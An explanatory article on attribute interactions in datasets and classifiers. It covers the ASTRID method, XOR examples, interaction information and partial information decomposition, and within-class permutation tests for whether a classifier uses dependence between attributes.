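# Interpreting classifiers through attribute interactions in datasets

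## What does it mean for attributes to interact?

In machine learning and statistics, an attribute interaction is a pattern that involves two or more attributes (columns) of a dataset jointly and does not show in any one of them alone. Much of the interest in interactions comes from the study of classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to assign an item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ill" and "healthy". Many of the most accurate classifiers combine their inputs in ways that nobody can see by inspecting the finished program. One way to understand a classifier is to find out which inputs it combines. *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2017) presents a method for this called ASTRID (Automatic STRucture IDentification). It divides the attributes into as many groups as possible such that a classifier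 loses no accuracy when it can combine attributes only within a group.

### Datasets, classifiers and main effects

The data are in a table. Each row describes one item, such as a patient, and each column holds one attribute, such as age or blood pressure. One more column holds the class. The diabetes dataset in the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to test learning methods, has 768 rows, eight attributes and two classes.

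A learning algorithm fits a classifier to some of the rows, the training data, and the remaining rows, the test data, are used to check it. Accuracy is the share of test rows for which the predicted class matches the recorded one. It means little without the class proportions. About 65% of the diabetes rows belong to the larger class, so always predicting that class would give an accuracy of about 0.65. Many classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. One of the two definitions of interaction below applies to these scores.

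An attribute has a main effect if the class proportions change with its value when one ignores all other attributes. If a disease is three times as common among older patients as among younger ones, age has a main effect. Main effects are easy to find because one can check each attribute separately. Freitas (2001), in *Understanding the Crucial Role of Attribute Interaction in Data Mining*, argued that most rule-learning algorithms of his time relied too heavily on main effects. Such an algorithm builds a rule one condition at a time, always adding the one that looks best at that step, so it passes over attributes that are useful only in combination with others.

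### An interaction with no main effects

Freitas illustrates the danger with a bank that wants to flag credit limits out of keeping with the customer's account balance.

| Credit limit | Account balance | Is the limit abnormal? |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | no |
| low | high | yes |
| high | low | yes |
| high | high | no |

This is the truth table of the exclusive or (XOR), which is true exactly when its two inputs differ. If the four rows are equally common, half of the customers with a low limit are in the abnormal class, as are half of those with a high limit and half of all customers. The credit limit therefore has no main effect, and neither does the balance, for the same reason, but the two together fully determine the class.

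This misleads the usual algorithm for building decision trees, which are classifiers that split the data on one attribute, then split each part on another, and so on. Freitas adds a third column, gender, that has nothing to do with the class but correlates with it slightly by chance. The algorithm puts gender at the root, however small the correlation, because neither of the two attributes that matter looks useful at the first step.

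In *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, Jakulin and Bratko define an interaction as a regularity that is present in a whole set of attributes but in none of its smaller subsets. Synergy occurs when two attributes together give more information about the class than the sum of what each gives alone, and their standard example is XOR.

Real data rarely contain such pure interactions. Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2016), in *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions*, constructed a less extreme example with 1,000 rows, split evenly between two classes, and four attributes. Attributes 1 and 2 carry information about the class only when combined, attribute 3 carries some on its own, and attribute 4 is noise. A support vector machine, a classifier that can fit a curved boundary between the classes, reached a test accuracy of 0.904. The researchers then shuffled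 the training data to destroy the relation between attributes 1 and 2 within each class, and retrained the classifier. Its average accuracy fell to 0.738, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Because of how the data were constructed, the remaining accuracy above 0.5 comes from attribute 3, and the accuracy lost by shuffling came from the interaction.

### Two definitions

Researchers use the word "interaction" in two senses, and they do not always notice when they have moved from one to the other.

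Henelius and colleagues say that attributes interact whenever they are dependent given the class. This dependence is a property of the class-conditional distribution P(X | C), which is the distribution of the attributes X among the rows of one class C. In the bank's table, among the rows with a normal limit, the limit is low in half and the balance is low in half. If the two were independent within this class, both would be low in a quarter of the rows, but both are low in half.

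Interaction in this class-conditional sense differs from ordinary correlation, and attributes can have either one without the other. In the XOR table, limit and balance are independent over all the rows, since each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of them, but they are dependent within each class. Jakulin and Bratko also give the reverse case, in which two attributes are separate, error-prone measurements of the same thing. For example, two laboratory tests for one disease will correlate strongly across a mixed group of patients because both track the disease. Among only the ill or only the healthy, the results vary only through errors, so if the errors are independent, the correlation disappears and the tests do not interact.

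With many attributes, the definition turns into a statement about groups. A grouping divides all the attributes into non-overlapping groups, and it fits the data if P(X | C) is a product with one factor per group. For the four-attribute dataset the right grouping is {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, which means

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | C) = P(x₁, x₂ | C) × P(x₃ | C) × P(x₄ | C).

Attributes 1 and 2 share a factor because their joint distribution can't be written as a product of two separate factors. The single group {1, 2, 3, 4} fits any data, so the informative grouping is the one with the most groups that still fits the data.

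The other definition concerns a function and makes no mention of how the attributes are distributed. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, say that a function F shows no interaction between x₁ and x₂ if one can write it as

F(x) = g(x without x₂) + h(x without x₁).

Put differently, the change in F when x₁ moves from one value to another must be the same whatever the value of x₂. If no such g and h exist, F is non-additive in the two attributes. Their example is sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, in which x₁ interacts with both x₂ and x₃, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact with each other. The idea extends to larger sets of attributes. The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has an interaction between every pair of attributes but no three-way interaction, because it is a sum of terms that each leave out one attribute. The function x₁ raised to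 the power x₂ + x₃ cannot be written as such a sum, so it has a three-way interaction.

When F is a classifier's score, non-additivity is a property of the classifier. XOR is non-additive in this case too. Let the score be 1 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal". Raising the credit limit from low to high changes the score by +1 if the balance is low and by −1 if the balance is high. If the score were additive, the change would be the same for both balances.

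Sorokina and colleagues say in a footnote that interaction in their sense is "completely unrelated" to dependence between variables, and they name Jakulin and Bratko as researchers who use the word for dependence. The warning was needed because the two senses get confused. Freitas defines two attributes as interacting when the relationship between the class and one of them changes with the value of the other, which is close to non-additivity. But a few pages later, he gives an example of "considerable interaction" that is actually a dependence, in which wings occur with feathers more often than with fur.

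Freitas's example of tuberculosis deaths in 1910 conflates dependence between two attributes with one attribute changing the other's effect on the outcome. New York had a lower death rate than Richmond, Virginia (0.19% against 0.22%), but Richmond had the lower rate within each of the two racial categories in the records. Freitas attributes this reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, to the interaction of city and race. The reversal arises because city and race depend on each other, with roughly 37% of Richmond's inhabitants and 2% of New York's in the category with the higher death rate. It would occur even if living in Richmond lowered the risk by the same factor in both categories, so that race did not change the effect of city.

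### From independence within classes to additive log-odds

A four-line derivation shows that class-conditional dependence and non-additivity are connected if one measures the classifier's output on the right scale. The footnote by Sorokina and colleagues is therefore a little too strong.

Suppose there are two classes, 1 and 0, and the attributes fall into two groups, A and B, that are independent of each other within each class. Write a for a row's values in group A and b for its values in group B. Then, for either class C,

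P(a, b | C) = P(a | C) × P(b | C).

Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the class given the attributes:

P(C | a, b) = P(C) × P(a | C) × P(b | C) / P(a, b).

When A and B are single attributes, this is the formula behind the naïve Bayes classifier, which treats every attribute as independent of every other within a class, and Jakulin and Bratko present it in that role. Now divide the expression for class 1 by the expression for class 0. The denominator P(a, b) is the same in both and cancels, which leaves the odds:

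P(1 | a, b) / P(0 | a, b) = [P(1) / P(0)] × [P(a | 1) / P(a | 0)] × [P(b | 1) / P(b | 0)].

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is therefore a sum:

log-odds = log [P(1) / P(0)] + log [P(a | 1) / P(a | 0)] + log [P(b | 1) / P(b | 0)].

The first term is a constant, the second depends only on the attributes in A, and the third depends only on those in B. This is an additive function in the sense of Sorokina and colleagues, so no attribute in A interacts with any attribute in B on the log-odds scale. The derivation does not restrict interactions within a group. Each additional group adds a term, and with more than two classes the same steps work for the log-odds of any class against a fixed reference class.

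The scale matters more than one might expect. In an invented example, 10% of patients are ill. Marker A is positive in 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and marker B in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The markers are independent within each class. The formula for the odds then gives the following.

| Marker A | Marker B | Odds of illness | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |
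| positive | negative | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
| negative | positive | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
| positive | positive | 4 to 3 | 57.1% |

A positive result on marker A multiplies the odds by six regardless of the result on marker B, so it always adds log 6 to the log-odds. On the probability scale, the same result adds about 6 percentage points when B is negative and 39 when B is positive. An analyst who tested the probabilities for additivity would therefore report an interaction, even though the two markers are independent within both classes. The predicted label is even less additive, because at a threshold of 50% the classifier outputs "ill" only when both markers are positive. An analyst who claims non-additivity therefore needs to specify which output they examined.

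The derivation concerns the true class probabilities. A trained classifier only approximates these, so its score may contain interactions that the data do not support. If groups of attributes are independent within each class, the log-odds are additive between the groups. Additive log-odds do not imply independence, however, because a dependence common to both classes may cancel in the division.

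### What one may want to know

Henelius and colleagues motivate their work with drug combinations and gene variants. In pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, each row might represent a patient, each attribute whether the patient takes a certain drug, and the class whether an adverse reaction occurred. Two drugs that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If few patients take both, neither drug has much of a main effect, so checking attributes one at a time will probably miss the pair.

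Genetics presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. A single nucleotide polymorphism is a position in the DNA at which people differ by one letter, and several such variants may affect disease risk only in combination. A thousand variants form 499,500 pairs and even more triples. Traditional regression requires the analyst to specify each suspected interaction and its mathematical form. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, does not require this, as Henelius and colleagues point out. However, any interactions it captures are left implicit in its trees.

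In these cases, the classifier is only a tool for finding structure in the data. The drug regulator uses it to learn about the drugs. The same goes for the bird counts that Sorokina and colleagues analysed. An eye disease was spreading slowly from the northeastern United States to other regions, so its effect on the number of birds in a given year depended on the location. The interaction between time and location reflected this spread.

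A classifier may not use an interaction that exists in the data. Henelius and colleagues also ran naïve Bayes on their four-attribute dataset, and its accuracy was 0.756 both on the original data and under every grouping they tried, including the one that separated attributes 1 and 2. The data contained the interaction, but this classifier could not use it. A hospital that wanted software to warn of adverse reactions would need to know this, because a classifier that cannot account for an interaction between two drugs will miss a dangerous pair however clearly it appears in the records. A classifier can also combine attributes that have no real connection, when it has fitted chance patterns in its training data.

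A patient who receives a warning is likely to also ask why the program made that prediction for them. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues address this question in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. A widely used family of methods answers it with Shapley values, an idea from game theory, which divide the prediction among the patient's attributes. The explanation for one row may differ from the explanation for the whole dataset. For example, a classifier may depend heavily on a pair of drugs, but the pair may play only a small part in its prediction for a patient who takes neither.

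### How the methods developed

In a 2001 review, Freitas considered attribute interactions the rule in real databases and complained that the literature rarely discussed them explicitly. Jakulin and Bratko adopted a measure of interaction from the psychologist William McGill's 1954 work, and in *Testing the Significance of Attribute Interactions* (2004) they added a test of whether an apparent interaction is more than chance. Both the measure and the test are applied directly to the data, without a classifier. In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (2010), Ojala and Garriga shuffled the attributes within each class and checked whether a classifier performed worse. This reveals whether the classifier exploits dependencies between attributes, but not which attributes those are. To identify them, Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues introduced GoldenEye in *A Peek into the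 Black Box* (2014). The algorithm searches for the groups of attributes that a given classifier uses together, and they tried it with 15 learning algorithms on 26 real datasets. GoldenEye describes the classifier as it stands, including anything learned from noise. ASTRID, which Henelius and Puolamäki developed from GoldenEye with Antti Ukkonen in papers from 2016 and 2017, retrains the classifier on shuffled data, with the aim of finding only the structure that is really in the data and that the classifier can learn.

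## Can interactions be measured from the data alone?

An analyst can measure an interaction among two attributes and a class without training a classifier, provided the dataset has enough rows. The usual tools come from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an attribute A is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks at it:

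H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where the sum runs over all values a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an attribute with four equally likely values has 2 bits. H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair, with each combination of values treated as one value.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one attribute reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B).

The mutual information of attributes A and B, I(A;B), is never negative, and it is zero only if A and B are independent. If C is the class, I(A;C) measures the main effect of A. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B | C), is the mutual information of A and B within each class, averaged over the classes. It is zero only if the attributes are independent within every class, so it measures the dependence that Henelius and colleagues call an interaction.

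### Interaction information

Jakulin and Bratko use McGill's interaction information instead, which compares the dependence within classes to the dependence over all rows:

I(A;B;C) = I(A;B | C) − I(A;B).

Writing out the entropies shows that this equals

I(A;B;C) = I(A,B;C) − I(A;C) − I(B;C),

or what the two attributes tell about the class together, minus what each tells alone. A positive value means synergy. A negative value means redundancy, where the attributes partly repeat each other.

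Suppose the class C is the XOR of two fair, independent bits A and B. Neither bit has a main effect, so I(A;C) = I(B;C) = 0. Together they determine C, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the interaction information is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit. If A and B are instead both exact copies of a class with two equally common values, each gives 1 bit alone and the two together still give only 1 bit, so the interaction information is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

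A negative value doesn't show whether the attributes are dependent within classes. The last two rows of this table use an invented medical test that is right 90% of the time, in a group where half the patients are ill.

| Attributes A and B | Mutual information within classes | Mutual information over all rows | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| two bits whose XOR is the class | 1 | 0 | +1 |
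| two exact copies of the class | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| two tests with independent errors | 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| one test, entered in two columns | 0.47 | 1 | −0.53 |

The separate tests, like the two laboratory tests described earlier, do not interact in the sense of Henelius and colleagues, but a test entered twice does, because the copy repeats its errors. Interaction information is negative in both cases, so a negative value does not distinguish them. A positive value is easier to interpret, since it can occur only if the attributes are dependent within at least one class.

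### Census records and mushrooms

Jakulin and Bratko show their results as an interaction graph, with a node for each attribute and a line for each interacting pair. The numbers on the graph are percentages of the class's entropy. In the UCI census dataset, where the class is a person's salary, the person's role in the family removes 20.7% of the uncertainty and marital status removes 19.6%. Their interaction is −19%, so together they remove 20.7 + 19.6 − 19 = 21.3%. If you already know the family role, marital status removes only another 0.6%.

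The mushroom dataset, where the class is whether a mushroom is edible, contains a large synergy. The shape of the stalk root removes 13.4% of the uncertainty about the class and the shape of the stalk only 0.75%, but their interaction removes another 55.5%, for a total of almost 70%. A program that ranked attributes one at a time would discard stalk shape.

Sums of single and pairwise contributions are only reliable for two attributes. When Jakulin and Bratko added odour to the two stalk attributes, the total came to about 120% of the entropy, which is impossible. Odour repeats some of the information in the stalk attributes, so a strongly negative four-way term must correct the total.

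They also cluster attributes by the size of the interaction information, ignoring its sign. In the census data, age, family, working hours and sex form one cluster, and occupation and education form another. These clusters look like the groupings described earlier but mean something different, because attributes can share a cluster merely because they are redundant.

### When synergy and redundancy cancel

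Interaction information can be zero even when there is a strong interaction. Jakulin and Bratko construct an example with three columns that take the values 0, 1 and 2. In 77.3% of the rows, the columns contain only zeros and ones and follow the XOR rule. In the other 22.7%, all three columns contain a 2.

Each attribute alone shows whether a row is an XOR row or a row of 2s, since a 2 appears either in every column or in none. Both attributes therefore provide the same 0.773 bits of information about the class. In the XOR rows, the two attributes together provide one more bit about the class, which averages 0.773 bits over the whole dataset. This synergy equals the redundancy, so the interaction information is zero.

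Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed reporting the two quantities separately. Their partial information decomposition splits what A and B tell about the class into redundancy R, which either attribute supplies; unique information U, which only one of them supplies; and synergy S, which requires both:

I(A;C) = R + U(A)

I(B;C) = R + U(B)

I(A,B;C) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

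Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves S − R, so interaction information is synergy minus redundancy. With more attributes, even this interpretation fails. Williams and Beer show that four-variable interaction information is +1 bit both for pure synergy, where the class is the XOR of three fair bits, and for pure redundancy, where three attributes are copies of the class.

The three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of one of them. Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each class, they calculate how much information each attribute gives about that class and keep the smaller amount. Their measure, I_min, is the average of these amounts over the classes. For the mixture of XOR rows and twos, I_min gives 0.773 bits of redundancy and 0.773 bits of synergy, as one would hope.

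### The dispute over redundancy

When the class has four values that record two independent fair bits, A and B, I_min finds 1 bit of redundancy between A and B even though they are independent. Whatever the class is, knowing either bit raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, which is worth 1 bit. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) recounts an objection by Harder and colleagues that I_min treats equal amounts of information as the same information. They wanted redundancy to be zero when the class simply records two independent attributes, a requirement known as the identity property.

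I find the objection persuasive at first sight, but there is a reasonable reply.

Suppose both bits are 0. Someone who knows only A and someone who knows only B can both rule out the class in which both bits are 1. Ruling out that class alone raises the probability of the true class from 1/4 to 1/3. The "shared exclusions" measure counts this shared knowledge as about 0.42 bits of redundancy. Since the interaction information is zero, synergy equals redundancy, so the synergy is 1, 0 or 0.42 bits depending on how redundancy is defined.

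No definition can have every property that researchers have asked for. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that the axioms of Williams and Beer, the identity property and non-negative parts cannot all hold together, because with three attributes the first two can force one of the parts down to −1 bit. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) traces the problem with three or more attributes to the assumption that the parts add up to the total. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends choosing a measure to suit the data and the problem.

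For two attributes, analysts who define redundancy differently will still agree on the interaction information, S − R, but may disagree about whether there is any synergy.

### Recent uses

*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces the usual single importance score with three numbers per attribute: its mutual information with the class, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. The paper applies the method to case studies from genetics and neuroscience.

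*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) uses plain interaction information to select promising pairs of attributes before fitting a small, readable classifier. The score mixes synergy with redundancy, which Krishnamoorthy accepts because it is used only for screening. On 40 datasets, the classifier's average AUC, a measure of how well it ranks one class above the other, was within 1.4 points of that of tuned ensembles of decision trees, with 14 to 28 times fewer components to inspect. It beat all the baselines on datasets with strong pairwise interactions and weak main effects, but that advantage may not carry over to typical data, because 16 of the 40 datasets were synthetic tests of interactions. Across all 40, the explainable boosting machine, an established interpretable method, had a slightly higher AUC. The classifier's performance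 also fell when the class depended on three or more attributes at once, a kind of interaction that a search over pairs can easily miss.

### Running out of rows

Searching for interactions among more than two attributes quickly requires more data than is usually available. Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations, and a class with two values doubles that number. A dataset the size of the diabetes data, with 768 rows, could cover at most 0.008% of the attribute combinations, so nearly every probability in the joint distribution would be estimated from one row or none. Two attributes and the class have only 50 combinations, with an average of about 15 rows each, but adding a third attribute reduces that average to about three.

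Another problem with partial information decomposition is that the number of parts grows very quickly with the number of variables. The diabetes data have nine variables, counting the class, and Williams and Beer put the number of parts for that many at more than 5 × 10²².

Numerical attributes such as blood pressure also have to be cut into bins first. Krishnamoorthy notes that bins that are too wide merge values that behave differently, while bins that are too narrow contain few rows, which makes the estimates noisy. Choosing bins for one attribute at a time is also risky. Jakulin and Bratko point out that in a numerical version of XOR, where the class depends on whether two attributes have the same sign, no cut on either attribute looks useful by itself.

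Small samples also bias the estimate upwards. If two attributes and the class are all independent, the true interaction information is zero, but the standard large-sample approximation gives an average estimate of

(a − 1)(b − 1)(c − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

where a, b and c are the numbers of values and n is the number of rows. For two five-valued attributes and two classes, that is about 0.015 bits with 768 rows and 0.12 bits with 100. Jakulin and Bratko warn that an analysis of 100 rows will turn up many positive interactions, few of them significant.

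### Testing for chance

To test whether an interaction is more than chance, Jakulin and Bratko try to rebuild the joint distribution of A, B and C from its pairs:

P(a,b) P(a,c) P(b,c) / [P(a) P(b) P(c)].

They rescale this so the probabilities sum to one, and measure how far it is from the observed distribution. They accept the interaction if the gap is larger than random sampling would plausibly produce. A chi-squared distribution gives the P-value, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance. The results closely matched those from 10,000 random resamples of the data, with a small fraction of the computation. The chi-squared approximation needs roughly five rows per cell, or 135 rows for three attributes with three values each.

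Jakulin and Bratko's graph for the German credit data, where the class is a customer's credit risk, shows how much the choice of interactions depends on the threshold. Having a telephone, the type of job and the length of residence individually provide almost no information about risk, and Jakulin and Bratko describe them as useful only in combination. But they drew every interaction with a P-value below 0.5, and none of the six in the graph has one below 0.18, so all six would disappear at the conventional threshold of 0.05. Because the test is strict, this does not prove that the interactions are spurious, but the graph is weak evidence for them. Testing many pairs weakens the evidence further, because some will pass by chance. Jakulin and Bratko acknowledge this and argue that the ranking of the P-values is what matters for their purpose. Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Dąbrowski, in *Testing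 the Significance of Interactions in Genetic Studies Using Interaction Information*, later developed a test based on resampling for genetics, where the number of candidate pairs is especially large.

### From the data to a classifier

In *Attribute Interactions in Medical Data Analysis*, Jakulin, Bratko and colleagues applied these measures to data on 112 patients who had received an artificial hip. The data had 28 attributes and a class for how well each patient was doing at least 18 months later. The strongest synergy, 0.064, involved the type of artificial hip. The physician on the team had not expected the positive interactions but could explain them all. For example, she considered neurological disease a high risk only when there were also complications during the operation. Her explanations are modest support, because 28 attributes form 378 pairs and an expert can often find a reason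 for a pattern after seeing it.

Naïve Bayes predicted the outcome correctly for 45% of the patients using all 28 attributes, and for at most 54% using only some of the attributes. The researchers then merged each of the four most synergistic pairs into a single attribute, and accuracy rose to 59%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the pairs using all the patients, including those they tested the classifier on, and reported the best of many settings.

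Naïve Bayes could not use the interactions until the researchers merged each pair of attributes into one column. The interactions were already in the records, and merging did not change their interaction information. Interaction information is computed from the table alone, so it is the same for every classifier trained on that table. To find out whether a particular classifier uses an interaction, researchers have to run that classifier, for instance on data in which the interaction has been destroyed.

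## How can one test whether a classifier uses interactions at all?

Ojala and Garriga's significance test, Test 2, shuffles a dataset within classes, which destroys every interaction but keeps the main effects. They study it alongside an older test, Test 1, which also destroys the main effects.

### The steps of Test 2

For Test 2, the analyst needs a dataset, a learning algorithm and a way to estimate the error, the share of rows that the classifier gets wrong. Analysts often estimate it by cross-validation, in which they split the rows into parts, train the classifier on all parts but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat this until every part has been left out once.

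1. Estimate the error on the original data.
2. Within each class, shuffle the values of every column independently of the other columns.
3. Train the classifier again on the shuffled data and estimate its error in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 k times and compute the p-value:

p = (number of shuffled datasets with an error no higher than the original + 1) / (k + 1).

In the bank's XOR table, the normal rows are either low on both attributes or high on both. After the analyst shuffles the balances among the normal rows, a low limit occurs with a high balance about as often as with a low one. Shuffling the balances among the abnormal rows has the same effect. Each class still has as many low limits and low balances as before, but the two classes now look alike, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

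The p-value is valid for any classifier. If the attributes are independent within each class, the probability of the data is a product with one factor for each value in each column, and shuffling a column within a class only changes the order of the factors. Every shuffled dataset therefore has the same probability as the original, which is the core of the proof by Henelius and colleagues. So if one sorts all k + 1 datasets by error, the original is equally likely to take any position, and it has at most a 5% chance of being among the 5% with the lowest error.

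The "+ 1" in the formula counts the original dataset along with the shuffled ones. As a result, p cannot fall below 1/(k + 1), so a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles. With five-fold cross-validation, 999 shuffled datasets and the original require 5,000 rounds of training.

### Why shuffling the labels is not enough

Test 1 uses the same formula but shuffles the class labels and leaves the attributes alone.

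| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst shuffles | class labels, across all rows | each column separately, within each class |
| What survives | dependence between attributes | main effects |
| What disappears | any relation between attributes and class | dependence between attributes within a class |
| Null hypothesis | attributes and class are independent | attributes are independent of each other within each class |

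Test 1 is the better known of the two. The Python machine learning library scikit-learn implements it as *permutation_test_score*, with 100 shuffles by default. In the documentation's example, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.810 on the original data and 0.505 on average after shuffling. The p-value is 0.010, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give.

A low p-value in Test 1 is not evidence of an interaction, because a single strong main effect can also produce a low p-value. Geneticists encountered this problem with multifactor dimensionality reduction (MDR), a method that searches for combinations of gene variants that separate patients from healthy people and then tests the best combination by shuffling the labels. In *A General Framework for Formal Tests of Interaction after Exhaustive Search Methods*, Edwards, Turner and colleagues (2010) simulated data in which variants affected the disease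 but did not interact. The label-shuffling tests of MDR and its version for family data were significant 591 times, while a test specifically for interaction was significant once.

The same thing had happened with real patients in an analysis of late-onset Alzheimer's disease, where every combination of two or three variants that included the gene APOE passed the label-shuffling test. None of them held up as an interaction when the researchers checked with regression and corrected for the number of tests. The combinations had passed because APOE has a strong main effect. Edwards and colleagues note that this isn't technically a false positive, since the null hypothesis is that there is no association of any kind, but that is the wrong null hypothesis for someone looking for interactions.

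Genetics also has a version of the shuffle in Test 2. *How to increase our belief in discovered statistical interactions*, which discusses large association studies, describes an "explicit test for epistasis" (interaction between genes) that shuffles each variant independently among the patients and, separately, among the controls. Researchers have since applied this approach to random forests.

### Two toy datasets

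Ojala and Garriga illustrate Test 2 with two small datasets, D1 and D2. They use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each row the class of the row most similar to it. The classifier makes no errors on either dataset, so its performance gives no sign that the two differ.

| Dataset | Error on the original data | Mean error after shuffling within classes | p-value in Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
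| D1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.358 |
| D2 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.001 |

On D2, no shuffled dataset gave an error as low as the original, and the classifier could no longer tell the classes apart. The information about the class was in how the columns combined. On D1, the classifier's performance hardly dropped. Since the original error was zero, a p-value of 0.358 means that the classifier also made no errors on about 36% of the shuffled datasets.

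The classifier needs several columns to classify D1 because each column is noisy and the others make up for its errors. But it can need several attributes without needing an interaction between them. Suppose five attributes each point to the correct class in 80% of rows, independently of one another within each class. One attribute gives an accuracy of 80%, and a majority vote among the five gives 94%. Shuffling within classes doesn't change the 94%, apart from chance variation, because each column still points to the correct class in 80% of rows and the columns were already independent within each class. In terms of the earlier derivation, each attribute adds its own term to the log-odds.

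The error of 0.62 on D2 is higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common classes. The likely cause is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one row at a time and is common for very small datasets. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that removing a row shifts the class balance of the remaining data towards the other class. With eight rows in each class, for example, holding out one row leaves seven of its own class and eight of the other. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 under this procedure, where 0.5 is chance level. A classifier using the five nearest neighbours was much less affected, with an average AUC of 0.48.

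Shuffling within classes makes the tilt worse, because it keeps each value's count in each class constant. Suppose a column has four crosses and four circles in each class. If the held-out row has a cross, three of the seven remaining rows in its own class also have one (43%), compared with four of the eight in the other class (50%). In every such column, the row therefore looks slightly more like the wrong class.

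This bias does not invalidate the p-value, because under the null hypothesis the original dataset goes through the same procedure and is biased in the same way. But the analyst should compare the original error with the errors on shuffled data, never with a theoretical 0.5.

### How strong does the dependence have to be?

Ojala and Garriga calculated the power of Test 2, the probability that it detects a dependence that exists, for a case with a simple formula. In this case, two attributes each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, so neither has a main effect. Their correlation is +ρ in one class and −ρ in the other.

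The log-odds can be calculated from the two densities. If the classes are equally common, everything cancels except one term:

log-odds = 2ρ x₁x₂ / (1 − ρ²).

The best possible classifier therefore only needs the sign of x₁x₂. For positive ρ, it predicts the class with positive correlation when the attributes have the same sign and the other class when they differ. To find its accuracy, write x₂ as ρx₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z, where z is another normal variable, independent of x₁. The point (x₁, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The directions in which x₁ and x₂ are both positive span an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ), and those in which both are negative span an equal angle. Dividing the sum by the full circle, 2π, gives

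accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Shuffling within classes removes both correlations, and the accuracy drops to 50%. Before shuffling, the best classifier is right 79.5% of the time at ρ = 0.8, perhaps less than one would expect from such a strong correlation. It is right about 67% of the time at ρ = 0.5 and only 56% at ρ = 0.2.

With 1,000 rows, Test 2 reaches 90% power at a correlation of about 0.2. Chance variation in the estimated error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so for the same power, the accuracy advantage would have to be about three times as large with 100 rows. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of around 0.6.

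These figures are for the best possible classifier. A real one has to learn the rule from the data, and it may be unable to. Naïve Bayes models each attribute separately and would fit the same bell curve in both classes, so it would do no better than chance before or after the shuffle.

### What a high p-value can mean

scikit-learn's documentation gives two explanations for a high p-value in Test 1: there may be no real dependency between the attributes and the class, or the classifier may have been unable to use it. The same ambiguity affects Test 2, with dependence between attributes in place of dependence on the class.

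Naïve Bayes, for example, can't use the dependence in the four-attribute dataset. When Henelius and colleagues shuffled all four columns separately within classes, the support vector machine did worse on all 250 shuffled datasets, which gives the minimum possible p-value of 0.004. Naïve Bayes had a p-value of 1.000, so they call it a poor test statistic for finding structure in data.

Trying another classifier can help narrow down the explanation for a high p-value. Henelius and colleagues computed the p-value of Test 2 for a support vector machine and a random forest on ten UCI datasets. On the soybean data, which have 35 attributes and 19 classes, the p-value was 0.26 for the support vector machine and 0.00 after rounding for the random forest. The random forest lost accuracy when the dependence between attributes was removed, so a complete absence of dependence can't explain the support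 vector machine's result. On the diabetes data both p-values were high, 0.59 and 0.89. This is somewhat better evidence that the data contain little useful dependence, but both classifiers could be failing to use the same dependence.

A high p-value can also arise because the attributes depend strongly on each other in a way that doesn't help prediction. Changing the classifier won't fix this, because Test 2 detects only dependence whose removal makes the classifier worse. Suppose somebody has entered the result of the earlier medical test, which is right 90% of the time, in three columns. The copies repeat each other's errors, so the best accuracy is still 90%. Shuffling within classes makes the copies look like three separate tests, and a majority vote among those is right 97% of the time. Shuffling therefore lowers the error, and the p-value is close to 1.

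### What a low p-value can mean

If p is low, the classifier does better on the original data than it would if the attributes were independent within classes. This does not show that the classifier combines the attributes in a non-additive way, because Ojala and Garriga's procedure shuffles the test rows as well as the training rows.

Suppose a disease has three markers. Every ill patient is positive on exactly two of them and every healthy person on exactly one, chosen at random. Naïve Bayes in effect counts the positive results, and it makes no errors. After shuffling, some ill patients will have only one positive marker or none, and some healthy people will have two or three. Counting now fails in about 26% of cases, so with enough rows the p-value will be very low. Naïve Bayes does not represent the dependence between the markers, but it still benefited from it, because the dependence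 made the original rows easier to classify.

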